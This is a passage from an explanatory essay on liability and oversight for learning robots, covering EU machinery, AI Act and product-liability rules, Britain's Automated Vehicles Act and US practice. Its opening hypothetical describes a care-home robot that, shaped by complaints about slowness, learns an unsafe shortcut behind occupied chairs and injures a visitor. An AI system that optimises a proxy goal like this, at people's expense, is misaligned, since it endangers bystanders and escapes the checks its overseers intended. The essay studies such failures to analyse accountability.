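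At first this looks like the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The maker had never seen the lounge and could not have predicted the shortcut. The people who corrected the robot only wanted it to hurry up or get out of the way.

But the maker could have foreseen that complaints about slowness would gradually push the robot towards tighter routes. If the maker set no minimum distance from chairs, or set one that the robot could learn to ignore, it deserves much of the blame. Suppose instead that it did set a sensible, fixed minimum, the gap met it, and the home's manager checked new routes every week. If the robot learned the shortcut on a Tuesday and the visitor fell the next day, probably nobody is to blame. She still needs money for her treatment, and insurance could provide it.

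Parliament suggested in its resolution that the longer a robot is trained, the more responsible its trainer should be, though it distinguished between skills gained from training and skills the robot learns by itself. If the 400 corrections count as training, the trainers are 60 people, some of whom may have dementia. If damages of €40,000 were divided equally among the corrections, they would pay €100 for each one. This would be unfair and useless, because none of them could see what the robot was learning from the others.

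All four gaps could appear in this case. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. The nurse on duty can't explain to the visitor why the robot was behind the chairs. If a local council runs the home, its officials may be unable to explain to the public why they considered the robot safe. Nobody had the job of checking what the robot had learned, unless the manager did so every week.

The robot also fails the tracking condition. People wanted it to be quick as long as it didn't endanger anyone, but it learned only to be quick. One test is whether it would have taken another route if someone had been standing behind the chairs. If it learned the shortcut when the gap was empty, it may not have learned to treat a person there as a reason to go round, much as the image software never learned to look at the animal.

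Whether anyone meets the tracing condition depends on how the maker and the home divided the work. Suppose the maker's engineers knew that corrections could change the route but assumed the home would check the changes, while the manager knew she was responsible for the robot but thought its route was fixed. Then nobody had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

This is fairly easy to fix. The robot could keep to its approved routes until the manager has seen a proposed change on a map and accepted it. She would need training to recognise a bad route and enough time to check the map carefully. If she then accepted a path behind occupied armchairs, it would be fair to hold her partly responsible. The maker would still be responsible for proposing a route that was too narrow.

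Making the robot an electronic person would add little. If the robot had €10,000, the visitor would have to find the other €30,000 elsewhere. The maker's other robots would keep learning shortcuts in other care homes, and the maker would have less reason to stop them. Compulsory insurance would serve the visitor better, especially if the insurer charged more for robots that change their routes without approval. The EU has since updated its product liability rules, under which the visitor would claim against companies instead of the robot.

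## European and British rules for machines that work unsupervised

The European Union rewrote the duties of the companies that build, sell and modify machines, rather than making robots legal persons. Britain has done much the same for self-driving cars. New EU liability rules, on who pays for an injury, cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. New EU safety rules, which a maker has to meet before selling a machine, apply from 20 January 2027.

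### What a supervisor must be able to do

The European Union's safety rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive, with no period in which makers can choose between the two, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers. The Machinery Regulation covers factory arms and warehouse robots, and probably delivery robots. It excludes weapons, machines designed for the police or the military, and motor vehicles under the EU's vehicle approval rules, so it does not cover robotaxis.

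The Regulation has special requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning a machine that can travel and work without constant input from an operator while performing all its essential safety functions itself. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", a remote link to a person who checks on it but doesn't have to watch it all the time. The link has to meet five conditions:

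- It gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is working and moving.
- It alerts the supervisor to any dangerous or unforeseen situation that needs a person, including one that is about to happen.
- It lets the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and nothing else.
- It allows these commands only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
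- If the link is inactive, the machine cannot operate.

This is much stricter than Arizona's law on delivery robots, which requires only an agent who is capable of monitoring the robot. But the Machinery Regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. It relies on alerts instead, and a machine can't send an alert about a person it hasn't detected. A second rule partly addresses this weakness by requiring the machine to work inside a protected zone or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. The machine's control system must also keep performing the safety functions when a supervisor gives an order, so a mistaken command to start shouldn't drive it into someone.

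The words "where relevant" could easily lead a maker and an inspector to disagree about which machines need a supervisor. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from Europe's farm machinery makers, describes the rule as "the possibility to have a supervisor", which sounds more optional than the legal text.

The Regulation also requires makers to reduce the strain on operators as far as possible, partly by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and a pace of work that the machine sets. Rafaela Vasquez's job in Tempe consisted of such monitoring, and warehouse workers complain about having to keep up with machines. These duties apply to the machine's design, so an employer can still set punishing targets for people working with a well-designed machine.

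For humanoids, the general rules on stopping matter more. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a loss of power or connection must not create a hazard. A two-legged robot that collapses when someone presses the button would have trouble meeting either requirement. However, the Regulation allows a stop that keeps the motors powered, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. It also accepts that existing technology may not fully achieve some of its objectives, in which case the maker must come as close as possible.

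### Machines that keep learning

A maker must assess a machine's risks before selling it. If the machine is designed to change its own behaviour, the Machinery Regulation requires the assessment to include the hazards those changes could foreseeably create. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, even while it is learning.

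The care-home robot that learned to squeeze behind occupied armchairs would probably break these rules. A maker can comply most easily by setting some limits that the robot can't change by learning. It is much harder to prove that no combination of permitted changes could be dangerous, and the Regulation gives no method for doing so.

A log of the safety software versions installed and of any interventions in the system must be kept for five years after each upload. A machine with self-changing behaviour must also keep data on its safety software's decisions for one year. If the robot in Tempe had kept such data, investigators might have learned why it suddenly reversed into Trudy Perez.

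However, both records exist only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the rules. The Regulation gives an injured person no right to them. She could ask a court to order disclosure under the new liability rules, but a company might object that it keeps the data only for regulators, and courts would have to settle the point. The data on decisions may also be gone, because the maker may delete it after one year, while an injured person usually has three years to sue.

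### When somebody else must check

For most machines, the maker does its own assessment and attaches the CE mark. The Machinery Regulation requires assessment by an independent inspection organisation, called a notified body, for six categories, including vehicle lifts and certain cartridge-powered tools. Two of the six concern AI. One covers safety components and the other covers systems built into machines, in both cases where machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function. For a built-in system, the notified body examines only that system, not the rest of the robot.

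A robot whose planner keeps learning can therefore avoid an outside check, as long as a fixed and separate system keeps people safe. This gives makers a good reason to keep the planner and the safety system separate, which engineers recommend anyway. But a distance monitor wouldn't recognise bleach, so such a robot could pass every check and still be semantically unsafe.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". If a company trains a neural network to detect people and then freezes it before sale, the network's behaviour came from machine learning but no longer changes, so it needs a notified body under one reading of the term but not under another. The answer matters for robots such as Agility's Digit 5, which uses vision software to decide when to sit down. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and a maker can check those itself if it follows official European standards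 that cover all the relevant requirements. If no such standards exist, it needs a notified body, whose identification number then follows the CE mark, where buyers can see it.

Manufacturers object mainly to unclear wording and late standards. In September 2025, the industry's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) warned that countries might interpret and apply the new requirements differently. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that manufacturers wanted at least 24 more months for the AI provisions. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), machine tool makers and others complained that the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. They also said small firms would struggle with the cost of complying with both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's separate cybersecurity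 law. They named two requirements, including the five-year software log. According to CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), they wanted the cybersecurity rules postponed until 11 December 2027.

The complaint about standards is fair, since a firm can't design a machine to an unpublished standard. But missing standards are a weaker reason to delay the logging requirement, because recording which software a robot runs is one of the easier requirements to meet. By August 2026 the EU had not moved the starting date.

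### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the right skills, training and authority.

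These duties address much of what went wrong in Tempe, but the staged fire experiment suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. Authority and a working stop button also do little to help a supervisor who has two seconds to act. However, Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, and a court could read that as a duty to give supervisors enough time.

The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the standards, guidance and national authorities weren't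 ready.

The Omnibus also moved machinery, including robots, to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so Article 14 no longer applies directly to a machine or its safety components. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until official standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

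*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on a site about the law, concludes that the protection "is not dropped, it is relocated". That describes the plan accurately, but the Commission still has to write the new requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, warns that the effect depends on what those requirements contain.

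For more than 18 months after January 2027, robots will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on supervisors and learning, but not the AI Act's additional rules. The most important of these additional rules may be the duty to report serious incidents, which the Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over. Those reports could begin to provide the injury figures that are missing for humanoids.

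Surgical robots are an exception because the Omnibus left medical devices in the part of the list where the full high-risk duties apply. From August 2028, Article 14 will cover any surgical robot that qualifies as high-risk, and the surgeon must be able to overrule it in practice, even during a very short cut.

### Who pays when a product injures someone

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, keeps strict liability, and an injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

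The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive from 1985 covered those placed on it before that date. Neither would have covered a robot that went on sale on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May 2026 by changing the 9 to an 8. Robots placed on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules, which will matter for years because companies use industrial machines for a long time.

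Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't use the directive itself against a private company and would have to rely on the old national law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the directive where they can.

The most important change for robots is that software now counts as a product, a position few American courts have accepted. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a robot it sells is still liable for the robot.

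The second change makes makers liable for some defects that arise after the sale. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A maker that can send updates counts as being in control.

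Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. This rule addresses much of the European Parliament's 2017 concern about robots that learn after they are sold. A maker might still argue that unsafe behaviour its robot learned in one care home is not "software" within the maker's control. A visitor injured by the robot could reply that the defect existed when the robot was sold, because it could already learn to ignore people.

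### A warehouse robot that changed overnight

Suppose a US company makes a robot that carries shelves, using software from a small French supplier to detect people. A Dutch firm imports the robot, and a warehouse in Germany buys one in March 2027. In June 2028, the American maker sends an update so that its robots stop less often for false alarms. The next morning, the warehouse's robot fails to stop for Marta, a worker kneeling beside a low shelf, and breaks her leg.

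| Company | Can Marta sue it under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| American maker | Yes, for a defect in the robot or the update |
| French software supplier | Yes, if its component was defective and made the robot defective |
| Dutch importer | Yes, because the maker is outside the EU |
| The maker's authorised representative in the EU, if it has one | Yes, for the same reason |
| Local dealer | Only if no liable company in the EU can be identified and the dealer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
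| Warehouse | Normally no |

Her claim against the warehouse depends on German rules about workplace accidents. That could change if the warehouse's own engineers had installed unofficial software that made the robot more dangerous. Under the Machinery Regulation, a business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's safety duties. It might also become liable as a manufacturer under the Directive, though this is less clear if it changes the machine only for its own use.

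Marta first has to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Her medical records, a witness and the date of the update should be sufficient. The court can then order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as its test results for the update, and to present it in a form she can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

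Under the Directive, the court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- Marta shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury.
- Proving the defect is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, and she shows that a defect is likely.

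The second route connects the two laws. If the updated robot can no longer reliably detect a kneeling person, it may break the Machinery Regulation's rule on detecting people, and that breach would require the court to presume a defect. Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect, as a broken leg is when a robot doesn't stop for people. The maker can try to rebut each presumption, for instance with a log showing that the robot braked but a wheel slipped on oil.

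Suppose the damages are €80,000. If a court finds Marta 25% at fault for entering an aisle reserved for robots, it may reduce them to €60,000. If the warehouse was also at fault for turning off the robot's warning lights, the maker still owes her the same amount. She can collect the whole sum from the Dutch importer, and no contract can take this right away from her. The importer can then try to recover the money from the American maker.

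The maker's one remaining strong defence is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would be hard to prove for an update that made robots stop less often, since an ordinary test with a kneeling dummy might have revealed the problem. It would be easier for a large neural network that fails in a way no researcher had described. Member states may keep or introduce laws that remove this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive, so Marta's chances could depend on where she works.

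The right to compensation also normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. This limit suits software badly because an ordinary update in the eleventh year doesn't restart the period, even if it makes an old robot dangerous. A substantial modification does restart it.

### The law that would have covered careless users

Marta might also want to sue whoever was supposed to be supervising the robot. Product liability doesn't cover that claim, because the claim is about carelessness rather than a defect. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such cases. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did.

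The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament leading work on the proposal, objected that the decision would benefit big technology companies. Claims about careless supervision now depend on each country's law. This probably pushes injured people towards suing the maker, even when the user was more to blame.

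Other critics said the proposal did too little for victims. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, argued that people should not have to prove fault in a system they can't inspect. In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker called the Commission's two liability proposals half-hearted because they relied on disclosure of evidence and narrow presumptions. His criticism still partly applies to the directive that survived. Marta benefits from a presumption only after she has found a lawyer, started a case and persuaded a judge that her claim is plausible. That may be worthwhile if she has broken her leg, but it won't be if she only has a bruise.

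### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. It changes who is responsible for driving, whereas the EU rules concern the product's manufacturer. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally with nobody controlling it or monitoring it to intervene immediately. The safety principles for these decisions must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a harder test than beating the average driver, the standard in Waymo's crash comparisons.

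Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the carmaker or software developer, responsible for keeping it safe and legal. If the vehicle still needs someone aboard who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how it drives. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and for the driving once the car has alerted them to take over and given them enough time. If nobody aboard has this role, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems on the journey. In a case like the one in Austin, the operator would be responsible for the remote assistant's wrong answer.

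The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez. Uber employed her to monitor the road and intervene immediately if needed, so under the Act's definition the car was not driving itself, and she would have remained the driver. The rule is clear and removes the temptation to call a car self-driving while relying on a person to catch its mistakes. But it leaves safety drivers in test cars in the same weak legal position as before.

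Regulators will be able to fine an authorised company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. This resembles the licensing system Phil Koopman wants for robotaxis in America. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or to withhold safety information from them. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Cruise's managers might have described the dragging in San Francisco more fully under such a law.

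Under an earlier British law, from 2018, a self-driving car's insurer pays the person the car hits and can then claim against whoever was responsible. This is simpler than Marta's route because the victim doesn't have to work out which company was at fault or prove a defect. It works for cars because their insurance is compulsory, and a similar scheme for delivery robots would need compulsory insurance too.

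Much of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations, and the government planned to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 ministers brought forward pilots of taxi and bus services with no safety driver to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. Until the authorisation system starts, no car can have a user-in-charge, and a person in the driver's seat generally remains legally responsible for the driving.

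### The American contrast

The United States relies more on recalls and lawsuits after something has gone wrong. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, as in its dealings with Waymo. Factory robots need no federal approval before sale, although surgical robots need FDA clearance. Injured people sue under state laws that differ on damages and on whether software is a product. They have broad rights to obtain a company's documents, which many Europeans have lacked. But many cases settle before a court examines the machine, and others move slowly. After four and a half years, the court in the Holbrook case was still deciding which claims could go ahead.
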